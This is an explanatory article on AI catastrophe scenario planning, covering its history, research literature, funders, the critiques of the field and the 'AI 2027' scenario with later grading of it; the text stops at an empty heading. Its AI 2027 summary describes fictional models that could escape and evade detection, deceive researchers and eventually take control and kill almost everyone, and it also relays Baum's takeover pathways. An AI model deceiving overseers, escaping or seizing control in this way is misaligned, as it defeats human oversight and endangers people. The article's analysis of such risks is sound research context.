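# Catastrophic thinking about AI: who practises it, why demand has risen, and what critics say

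## What catastrophic thinking is and where it came from

Catastrophic thinking about artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate study of how advanced AI could cause a disaster and what would happen next. Its purpose is to help governments, companies and insurers prepare. The phrase describes an activity that its practitioners call scenario planning, threat modelling, preparedness or existential risk research, depending on where they trained and who employs them. In 2023, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, launched a "Preparedness" team, and its rival Anthropic wrote a "Responsible Scaling Policy". *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a primer from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites both as efforts to deal with catastrophic risk.

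Catastrophic thinking differs from what psychologists call catastrophising, which is taking the worst outcome to be the likely one. Someone who has a headache and is sure it is a tumour is catastrophising. A hospital manager can work out how many beds an epidemic would fill while thinking an epidemic unlikely. Herman Kahn, the American nuclear strategist who features in most histories of the subject, drew the same distinction in *In Defense of Thinking* (1962). He wrote that people had to face the possibility of nuclear war but should not "assume the worst is inevitable", because those who do see preparation as useless, so they give up and prepare badly.

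Definitions of a catastrophe differ in how bad an event must be. CNAS defines catastrophic events by the strain they put on governments. A catastrophic event demands the highest level of state response and at first overwhelms it, while an existential one would overwhelm every state and end in extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation. Existential risk researchers set a much higher threshold for catastrophe. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the United Nations disaster office, describes global catastrophic risks as events that could drastically change the course of human society or kill between 10% and 25% of the world's population, with recovery still possible. Ten per cent is now about 800 million people, so a banking collapse that a finance minister would call a catastrophe falls far short of that threshold.

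### Scenarios, forecasts, exercises and threat models

The work has four main products, which readers often confuse. A financial meltdown from AI trading, one of the possible disasters on CNAS's list, can illustrate all four. The details below are invented.

A scenario describes one possible course of events, not necessarily the likeliest. For example, an analyst might write that by the spring of 2029 most large banks use trading agents that run on the same underlying AI model. A false report of a default prompts the agents to sell the same bonds within the same minute. Prices collapse, lenders demand more collateral, and two banks fail before the weekend. Kahn (1967), in *The Use of Scenarios*, called a scenario an attempt to describe "a hypothetical sequence of events" that could plausibly lead to a given situation. Not everyone uses the term his way. *Defining scenario* (2018), a journal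 article on the term, repeats a complaint from 1991 that few techniques in futures studies have caused so much confusion. The best-known AI scenario, *AI 2027*, dates from 2025.

A forecast states how likely something is, or when to expect it, in a way that someone can later score. "There is a 3% chance that AI agents will force a major exchange to close for a full day before the end of 2030" is a forecast. One forecast proves little either way, but a forecaster who makes several hundred builds up a record. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Muehlhauser (2016) later checked forecasts from the book in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. A scenario can't be checked in this way, because its author never said that it would happen.

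In a tabletop exercise, people play decision-makers and respond to an invented crisis as it unfolds. For example, officials from a finance ministry, a central bank and a stock exchange might be told at 9:40 that bond prices have fallen 12%, and at 9:55 that one bank cannot tell whether its agents are still selling. Somebody has to decide whether to close the market, and the group may discover that no one present is sure who has the legal power to do it.

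A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and where people could stop it. Here the steps would be a shared model, a shared error, simultaneous selling, demands for collateral and then bank failures. The analyst lists a possible barrier to each step, such as a cap on how much trading may depend on one model, an automatic halt when prices drop too fast, or emergency loans. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) argues for more detailed causal pathways like this one, so that people can design tests and safeguards for each stage.

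Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* (the "x" stands for "existential") argues that forecasting has a poor record on AI. Experts disagree widely, and their answers shift with the wording of the question. Forecasters like to start from how often similar events have happened, but AI has no close enough precedent. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress, the combined predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus only narrowly beat chance. In another tournament, AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with unusually good track records, debated for months, but the two groups did not converge on the risk of extinction from AI. Convergence Analysis therefore recommends that planners supplement forecasts by testing a plan against several different futures.

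Scenario planners still have to choose which futures to consider. According to Convergence Analysis, Kilian and colleagues listed 14 uncertain features of AI development, from its speed to the state of international governance, with 47 possible values among them. These combine into 15,116,544 scenarios. The team surveyed experts about each feature and used a computer method to reduce the total to four. But any errors in the experts' forecasts carry over into those four, a problem scenario planning was supposed to avoid.

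Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) is wary of all these methods, and of what it calls "futurethink", the use of fictional scenarios to make predictions about AI and other new technologies. But it concedes that the usual alternative, in which planners multiply the probability of each outcome by the harm it would cause, has a weakness, because people round very small probabilities down to zero. Before the September 11 attacks in 2001, the FBI and the US aviation regulator had warnings about aircraft being used as weapons but did not act on them, because they thought such a plot highly unlikely.

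### From nuclear war planning to AI

Kahn started at RAND, a research corporation that advised the US Air Force. According to strategy+business, he began telling brief stories in the late 1940s about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons, and scenario planning grew from these. Christianity Today quotes him as saying there was "a dearth of people with relevant practical experience" of thermonuclear war, so theory had to substitute for experience. People who study AI disasters also have little practical experience to draw on.

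Kahn's *On Thermonuclear War* came out in 1960. It grew out of twelve hours of lectures at Princeton and sold 30,000 copies, according to Wohlstetter's *Herman Kahn* (2010). Some reviewers were appalled, and the mathematician James Newman called it "a moral tract on mass murder". Two years later, Kahn answered that much of the criticism had nothing to do with whether he was right. Some people held that nobody should think about nuclear war in detail, others that only the military or the government should, in secret, and others that the public should never see the results. Kahn replied to those who found the work callous that nobody wants a surgeon to keep remarking on how much the cut hurts. To those who thought reason useless against irrational leaders, he pointed out that an engineer can design a safe asylum by taking the inmates' irrationality into account. He was less sure about public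 discussion. He granted that some of the objections might be sound, but wrote, "I do not know for sure, but I think they are wrong."

In 1961 he co-founded the Hudson Institute, whose *Choosing a Perspective on the Future* describes one of his methods, in which an analyst picks a future to avoid and then asks what sequence of events might produce it. Anyone who builds a threat model today uses this method almost unchanged.

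Business took up the technique through the oil company Shell. In 1967 two of its planners, Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, joined an exercise that Kahn led at Hudson, which gave Shell two scenarios for the year 2000. In the "Belle Epoque", trade and growth continued and multinationals dominated world industry. In the "world of internal contradictions", oil-producing states restricted supply, Western governments stepped in to regulate, and the big oil companies declined and died. Wack later claimed that a further set of scenarios, from 1972, had let Shell foresee the price rise that followed the oil embargo of 1973–74, and management writers have repeated the claim ever since. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history based on Shell's scenario archives, treats this story as largely myth-making. It also presents the scenarios as tools of influence, noting that Shell circulated the first batch to British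 and American policymakers to alert them to the threat from the oil producers' cartel, OPEC.

Universities came to the subject later. Sundaram and Mani, who write as insiders at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, follow an earlier history that divides the field into three overlapping waves. The field began with scientists such as Einstein and Szilard, who feared what others would do with nuclear physics. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a unified field and gave existential risk its usual definition: a risk that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, now closed, opened in 2005, and the Cambridge centre opened in 2011. More recent work draws on many disciplines and focuses more on how failures spread through connected systems than on single triggers. Publications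 have multiplied since about 2010.

AI was on the list from early on, but as a hypothetical. Authors since the 1960s had imagined machines that outwit their makers. In *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (2024), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute dates the shift from hypothetical to real concern to ChatGPT and GPT-4, arguably the first real systems to make people worry about an AI takeover. Baum judges that the models of mid-2024 fell well short of what a takeover would require. He still describes two ways one might happen, warning that they are illustrations and not predictions. In one, a single system seizes the world's resources in pursuit of a trivial goal. In the other, firms hand over more and more of the economy to AI because it is profitable, until nobody can remove the automation without causing a collapse.

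In November 2023, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which affirmed that AI could do "catastrophic" harm. Koessler and Schuett (2023), at the Centre for the Governance of AI, urged AI companies to borrow risk assessment techniques, including scenario analysis, from other industries where mistakes can kill.

### The same quarrel in climate science

Climate scientists have argued over whether their field neglects the worst cases. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that there were few quantitative estimates of the worldwide impact of 3°C of warming or more, even though the world was on course for between 2.1°C and 3.9°C by 2100. The paper blamed international targets, which drew research towards 1.5°C and 2°C, and scientists' reluctance to sound alarmist, which the consensus process of the UN's climate panel reinforced. It added that analyses of how one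 disaster sets off another are harder to do.

Kemp and colleagues' case for studying the worst outcomes starts from deep uncertainty, where experts cannot settle the probabilities or even the range of outcomes. A planner without usable probabilities can still compare policies by how badly each might turn out, but she needs to know what the bad outcomes are. Kemp and colleagues also thought that knowing the worst could move people to act, as they believed research on "nuclear winter" had moved people towards disarmament in the 1980s.

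Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that scientists should study such scenarios. But they denied that anyone was neglecting these scenarios, and said that the climate panel's reports and public debate already relied too heavily on an extreme emissions pathway. In their *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), Kemp and colleagues insisted that the risks were "neglected, plausible, and safe to study". Both sides may be right, because researchers can cite the most extreme pathway constantly and still know little about how a society would break down under it.

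### Why study something improbable

Kemp and colleagues were writing about dangers whose probability nobody can determine precisely. An older argument applies even when an expert has calculated a probability and found it tiny. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that a risk assessment gives the chance of disaster only on the assumption that its reasoning is sound. If the chance of a mistake in that reasoning is much larger than the estimated risk, the reader learns very little from the estimate.

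Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A that the reasoning is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of X given A. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, and a reader gives it only a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. She also thinks disaster unlikely even if it is flawed, again one in 1,000. The first half of the sum is one in a billion times 0.999, which is still about one in a billion. The second half is one in 1,000 times one in 1,000, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and 99.9% of it comes from the possible flaw.

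One in 1,000 is a fair estimate of how often experts make mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of retractions in biomedical journals, which suggests that between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 would be withdrawn if every journal faced the same scrutiny as the top ones. Physicists make mistakes too, even when lives are at stake. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the crew.

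Their main test case was the particle collider. Some people feared that collisions at Brookhaven in New York might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet. A safety analysis put the chance below two in a billion for each year of operation. But the analysis had about 30 steps, and if each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the analysis had wrongly counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety. Even in a dangerous universe, any observer will find that their own planet has survived. Their corrected figure was lower still, under one in a trillion a year. The episode gives no reason to think the collider was dangerous, but it shows that experts can miss a flaw in a very important argument.

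*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that a physicist who had worked on the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, near Geneva, spoke of odds of catastrophe below 10⁻⁴⁰. Human reasoning is not nearly reliable enough to support a figure that small.

One objection is that the true risk could also be lower than the report says. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but when the stated risk is one in a billion, the true risk can't be much lower and could be far higher. Another objection is that any argument could contain an error, so some doubt always remains. Independent arguments can reduce that doubt. If two each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The CERN safety report applied this principle by giving separate arguments, all of which would have to be wrong for its safety case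 to fail.

The formula's weak spot is that it needs an estimate of the risk of disaster if the reasoning fails. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what that number should be, and the result depends heavily on it. Lowering it in the example from one in 1,000 to one in a million reduces the total to about two in a billion, hardly more than the report's figure.

One objection is that the argument proves too much. Nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world, so perhaps the argument would prohibit everything, or at least justify studying anything. Ord and colleagues reply that no one can name a plausible way for a pencil to do it. Holding on to the pencil is then just as likely to end the world as letting go, and the two possibilities cancel out. The same reply answers the milder worry about research, because without a mechanism there is nothing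 to investigate. But the reply depends heavily on what counts as plausible, and people disagree about that far more for AI than for pencils. Much of threat modelling is an attempt to settle that disagreement one step at a time.

Philosophers call a related worry "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger persuades you to hand over your wallet by promising a reward so large that even a very small chance of it seems worth the money. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) rejects the comparison for AI because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". That is fair, but the formula adds little when the probabilities are already high. If someone puts the risk at 10%, a small allowance for error might raise it only to 10.001%. The formula matters to people who think the risk is negligible. Baum uses it this way, arguing that a danger this severe can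 deserve analysis even when experts agree that the risk is minimal, because they may be mistaken.

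## The research literature: how far it has grown and who writes it

Academic writing about global catastrophes grew roughly fifteenfold between 2010 and 2023. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) found around ten documents for 2010 and more than 150 for 2023, or about 23% growth a year. Their review covers disasters of every kind, from supervolcanoes to pandemics, and AI is its largest subject. Its nine authors work in the field themselves, and include Luke Kemp, who led the *Climate Endgame* paper, and Lalitha Sundaram, who co-wrote the review of existential risk for the UN.

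### How the authors sorted 3,437 documents

On 3 July 2024 the team searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work, for documents containing "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" in the title, the abstract or, where available, the full text. The search returned 3,437 results. Hardly anyone outside the field uses "global catastrophic risk", which dates from 2008. Searching for "existential risk" returns a lot of irrelevant material, because people also write about existential risks to a single patient or industry.

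To find distinct lines of research, the team used bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar if they cite the same works. A shared reference counts for less when many other documents cite it too. Suppose two papers both cite Bostrom's 2002 article on existential risk and an obscure report on grain storage. If 200 documents in the collection cite Bostrom, that reference adds 1/200 to the strength of the link between the two papers. If only four cite the grain report, it adds 1/4, fifty times as much. The grain report gets more weight because almost everyone in the field cites Bostrom, but two authors who have both read the grain report are probably working on the same problem. Software then sorted the documents into groups with unusually strong links between their members.

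The authors read titles and abstracts from each group and dropped the groups that most of them thought irrelevant, along with a few that held few useful documents. That left 1,105 documents in ten groups: the foundations of the field, AI, climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism (the ambition to overcome human limits through technology), food security after a disaster, risk management, reasoning about risk, and new biotechnologies. About half of the original results shared too few references with the rest to be placed in any group, sometimes because OpenAlex had an incomplete reference list. The authors went through these by hand and found some important work on AI, including Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*.

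Despite the overall growth, output dipped in 2020 in almost every cluster except pandemics, probably because researchers switched to COVID-19. The yearly totals still contain some irrelevant documents, but an older collection that researchers tagged by hand shows the same upward trend.

AI accounts for about a quarter of publications in a typical year, or perhaps 40 documents in 2023, with climate change close behind. Most documents in the AI cluster deal with human extinction. Others cover nearer problems, such as malfunctions and malicious attacks, or whether an AI could deserve moral consideration. The cluster also includes papers by sceptics who think the danger is exaggerated. Nuclear war has no cluster, although the tradition began there. Its specialists had their own field decades before anyone spoke of existential risk, and most of their papers share few references with the newer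 literature.

### Who the authors are

Authors in the United States and Britain contribute about 60% of the publications. Germany, Australia and Canada also contribute a good deal, but very few authors work outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. About 75% of the authors are men, according to software that guesses gender from first names. All ten of the most prolific authors are men. The share of men is highest in food security, at around 85%, and only the pandemic and biotechnology clusters have close to equal numbers of men and women.

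Seth Baum and David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after a catastrophe, have published the most. A small group of authors wrote most of the documents in their two clusters, the foundations of the field and food security. Jehn and colleagues found no such concentration in the AI cluster.

Influence is more concentrated than authorship. The review names Bostrom, Toby Ord and Milan Ćirković as the field's most influential researchers, based on citations and OpenAlex's relevance scores. The AI cluster shares many of its references with the foundations cluster, and papers across the field tend to cite the early works, probably for their definitions, so a large group of researchers now uses vocabulary that came from a few people.

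### What the count misses

Much of the technical research on advanced AI never reaches a journal. Researchers post it on sites such as the AI Alignment Forum, and a 2022 study that the review cites found only a small fraction of AI alignment research in conventional academic outlets. The count therefore understates both the amount of AI research and its share of the literature. It also makes AI research look more philosophical than it is, because the missing posts are often technical.

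Think-tank reports and company documents go missing for a related reason: OpenAlex handles publications poorly when they lack a DOI, the permanent identifier that academic publishers assign to their articles. The review gives a BBC article and scientific blogs as examples, and many policy papers and company safety frameworks lack DOIs too. This again understates the amount of AI work, especially practical work such as writing a threat model for a minister or deciding which tests a new model must pass.

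The effect of leaving out work that uses neither search term is harder to judge. An engineer can publish a method for detecting deception in AI models without mentioning existential risk. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, identified 2,874 papers purely about AI safety at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. That is more than twice the number of documents on all subjects in the ten clusters, although many of the conference papers concern ordinary reliability rather than disaster. The search also misses much of the large literatures on nuclear winter, extreme climate change and ecosystem collapse, which rarely use either term. So the count understates the volume of AI work but may overstate AI's share of all research on catastrophe.

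The search took place in mid-2024, before the large increases in AI safety funding in 2025 and 2026, so the AI cluster is probably much bigger now. Both search terms are English, so the count will have missed most of what Chinese researchers publish in Chinese.

### Where the work happens

University centres started the field, but the best known of them, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, shut on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, the institute blamed "administrative headwinds" within the university's philosophy faculty, which froze its hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. Its backers had included Elon Musk, the European Research Council and the Future of Life Institute, according to 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk continues,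 and three of the review's nine authors work there.

Non-profits are growing fastest. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes grants of $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, will get $68 million over three years, more than double what Coefficient Giving gave it over the previous four years. Older non-profits, such as Baum's Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, study a wider range of disasters.

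Think tanks such as CNAS and RAND write mainly for governments. In 2024 RAND assessed six global catastrophic risks, including AI, after Congress passed a law on managing such risks. AI companies have their own teams, such as OpenAI's Preparedness team, and Britain set up what is now its AI Security Institute in 2023. The boundaries between these institutions are not always clear. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft are among the backers of the British institute's Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million.

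Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's drawbacks by building their own institutions, but may have lost some of its strengths. One is review by strangers, which forum posts and internal company documents don't require.

### Who pays

Most of the philanthropic money comes from a few donors. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), compiled by the grant-making platform Manifund, gives estimates for 13 funders as of 1 November 2026. The six that expect to give the most are below. The figures cover AI safety as a whole, much of which involves no scenarios or threat models.

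| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no estimate | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |

Manifund's estimates for 2025 add up to about $570 million, and Coefficient Giving gave roughly 70% of that. If the forecasts for 2026 are right, the total will more than triple and Coefficient Giving's share will fall to just over half. These totals include some money twice because funders also give through one another.

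Separate funds can also share a donor. Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Moskovitz also supplied about $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. The rest came from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. However, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports more than $200 million from other donors that year, across all its causes.

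Few new donors have joined the established funders. According to the compiler's note accompanying the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) on the forum LessWrong, the big funders other than the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time. Money from the OpenAI Foundation poses a different problem, because the foundation owns a large stake in a company whose products the research is supposed to examine. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees.

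Few people decide where AI safety funding goes. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, says that most of the capital waiting to enter the field depends on "a tiny number" of advisers, and estimates that a new grantmaker would move more than $30 million in the first year. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs active approval from only one person besides the official who investigated it, so two people's judgement can determine whether an organisation exists. Coefficient Giving made the change to speed up decisions, and in one case approved $10 million 12 days after the first conversation.

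Research on other disasters gets much less money than research on AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), an outside analysis of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, estimates that about $29 million of $34 million went to AI that year. Biosecurity got about $2.6 million, and all other global catastrophic risks together got about $161,000, less than half of one per cent of the total.

Some funds are closing too. EA Funds, which grew out of the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers), shut its Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026 and replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund. The AI Safety Fund, which an association of leading AI companies set up in 2023, appears to be winding down.

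### The charge of insularity

Sociologists have asked how much this closeness affects the ideas. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied AI safety researchers as an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share beliefs about what is true and what matters. They traced how ideas spread through career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A student might discover the subject on a forum, get career advice from a sympathetic charity, win an essay prize and then apply for a grant, without having to persuade anyone outside the community. Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, wrote when announcing a talk by Ahmed that members work across industry, academia and policy organisations, which secures them a continuing say in debates about AI.

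The research community can also shape what "AI safety" means. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) observes that many definitions limit the term wholly or mainly to catastrophic harms. Anyone who accepts such a definition has already decided which harms the field should worry about. Whether this draws attention away from present harms is a related but separate dispute.

Some critics go much further. *Whose Safety?* (2026) takes up an argument by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that the movement's intellectual roots lie in eugenics, and objects that safety frameworks are designed internally, without democratic deliberation. The movement's origins cannot show whether a particular threat model is sound. The objection about deliberation is stronger, because a global catastrophe would affect everyone, and most people live in countries that contribute almost nothing to this literature.

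There is some evidence that AI safety researchers collaborate mostly with one another. In Roytburg and Miller's network of researchers who had published at least two papers on AI safety or AI ethics, 83% of collaborations were within one of the two groups, and 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between them. But the ethics researchers kept to themselves almost as much as the safety researchers did. Roytburg and Miller's keyword-based classification also put 51% of the researchers in a mixed category, so the 83% figure overstates the separation.

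Some of the criticism comes from inside the field. In 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Kemp criticized existential risk studies for relying on technological fixes and called for a more diverse field and more democratic policy-making. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) credits AI safety with responding to its critics by expanding to cover governance and whole systems, including the people who use them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a code of conduct that would have researchers document their methods, share their materials publicly and disclose the results of adversarial tests. The code would help outsiders check the community's claims but would not give them a say in which questions get funded.

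Jehn and colleagues want to broaden the field's membership through mentoring schemes, conferences outside the US and Britain, regional research centres and funding for people in countries that now contribute little. They also want a journal or a curated collection of preprints, though they concede that the field may be too small for its own journal. They call for more work on neglected dangers such as nuclear war and ecosystem collapse, and closer ties with the people who already study them, but without cutting AI research. Most of this would need new money. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, funded their own review.

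## AI 2027: a detailed scenario and its record so far

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI might advance from clumsy assistants in mid-2025 to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost everything, by the end of 2027. Its authors called the scenario their best guess, which not every scenario is, and said they were aiming for predictive accuracy. It includes many dates and quantities, so readers can score parts of it as they would a forecast.

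Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, heads the AI Futures Project, a small research group. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published a shorter scenario that anticipated sweeping export controls on AI chips, $100 million training runs and models that reason step by step. It also got many things wrong, as he and his AI 2027 co-authors acknowledge. Among those co-authors, Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative, Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was studying computer science at Harvard. Scott Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote AI 2027 to make it more engaging.

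### The story and how the authors wrote it

The story follows OpenBrain, an invented AI company three to nine months ahead of its rivals. In 2025 its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, are unreliable and expensive. OpenBrain builds enormous data centres and trains new models largely to speed up its own research. The training that teaches them to write code and browse the web also makes them good at hacking. In January 2027 the safety team finds that the newest model, Agent-2, might be able to break into servers, copy itself and evade detection if it escaped. OpenBrain therefore keeps it in-house, but Chinese spies steal it. By March OpenBrain is using AI programmers that outperform its best engineers, and for the rest of the year each generation of AI does more of the work of designing the next.

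In the autumn, researchers find evidence that Agent-4, which by then does most of the research, has been deceiving them. The scenario then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain and the government carry on because they fear China, and AI systems eventually take control and kill almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain and the government shut Agent-4 down and build successors whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, but a small committee of officials and executives gains enormous power.

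Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, and say they were not trying to reach any particular outcome. They added the second ending to show a more hopeful course from roughly the same premises. They drafted one period at a time to the end, then threw the draft away and started again. They extrapolated trends and ran about 25 tabletop exercises, which can suggest how officials might behave where there is no trend to extend. More than 100 people gave feedback, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical research.

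The title has misled many readers about what the authors expected. In April 2025 they thought 2027 was the most likely single year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at any intellectual task. But their medians, the dates by which they thought there was a 50% chance that AGI would have arrived, were later. For example, suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and smaller chances in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the total chance passes 50%. In November 2025 the authors added a clarification to their website.

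### Grading the first year

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), published ten months after the scenario, compared its predictions for 2025 with what happened. It found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most qualitative predictions were on schedule. In July 2026, a preliminary analysis with more data raised the figure to about 75%.

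The percentage measures speed relative to the scenario, so 1x means that events are keeping pace with it and 0.5x means that they are moving half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after six months, so its valuation rose at roughly a third of the predicted pace, or about 0.33x. OpenAI's revenue exceeded the prediction, reaching an annual rate of about $20 billion rather than $18 billion.

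Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the multipliers for different categories of prediction and got between 58% and 66%, depending on the method. Across the individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%. These figures give more weight to categories with many predictions, and they thought them a worse guide.

Dividing the time from publication to any event in the story by the multiplier gives the event's new date. The scenario's "takeoff", from full automation of coding to superintelligence, lasts through 2027. It starts in January, 21 months after publication. At the 65% pace, 21 months becomes about 32 (21 ÷ 0.65), which moves the start to December 2027 and the end to mid-2029. At July's 75% pace, the takeoff would run from roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028. In February the authors thought even the 65% schedule was too fast, because they expected growth in computing power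 and staff to slow. Their adjusted dates were mid-2028 to mid-2030.

AI 2027's least accurate benchmark forecast was for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The scenario predicted that the top score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model managed 74.5%. Respondents to a separate survey were also too optimistic about this test, predicting 88% by the end of the year, when the actual score was 81%.

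The authors graded their own predictions, and some of the grades depended on judgement. One measure was the "time horizon" calculated by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. Progress on it ran at 1.04x the pace of the central path in the authors' model, but only 0.66x the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error. Another passage describes coding AIs that take instructions through office chat programs. The authors judged it "fairly accurate", though they did not think many people used coding AIs that way. Still, their result of 65% was not flattering, and they published the spreadsheet, so critics can redo the calculations.

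The grades cover the part of the scenario that was easiest to predict. AI had not yet taken over AI research in 2025, so that year's events can't show whether what *AI 2027* says would happen next is right.

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update*, from April 2026, comes from outside the scenario's team but is not entirely independent, because FutureSearch's forecasters had contributed to the timelines research published with the scenario. They were the most cautious participants in that research. They had forecast superhuman coders for 2032 and found the story far-fetched.

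A year later the reviewer found many parallels. Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that discovered thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Anthropic's testers said this ability was a by-product of general improvements in coding and reasoning, as it is for OpenBrain's models in the scenario. Anthropic gave only about 40 organisations access to the model, which resembles OpenBrain's secrecy about Agent-2 but came nine months earlier than in the scenario.

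The political parallels are looser. In the scenario, the Pentagon quietly expands its contracts with OpenBrain, and employees sympathetic to safety concerns later lose their influence or their jobs. In reality, the Pentagon signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic in July 2025, then declared the whole company a "supply chain risk" in February 2026 after it refused to drop some limits on how the military could use its models. A federal judge blocked the designation. FutureSearch counts this as a partial match, but a stricter grader could call it a miss. China, which has a major role in the scenario, had done little that was publicly visible. The reviewer admitted having no way to measure how many details were right, and brought the forecast for superhuman coders forward by only one year, to 2031.

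### Forecasts that moved in both directions

During 2025 the authors' forecasts moved further past 2027. By January 2026 Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "Automated Coder" had moved to late 2029 and Lifland's to early 2032. They define this milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software.

Three months later both men reversed course and moved their median forecasts earlier, Kokotajlo to mid-2028 and Lifland to mid-2030, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). METR's time horizon had kept growing fast with newer models, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the length of the tasks he thought an Automated Coder would need to complete with 80% reliability, from tasks that take a person three years to tasks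 that take one year. He did this largely because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much.

In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two methods. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, and the other extrapolates how much AI speeds up those companies' programmers. Their forecast dates became only slightly earlier.

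The next change was much larger. On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the team's most bullish member, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The team also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

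### The evidence behind the November update

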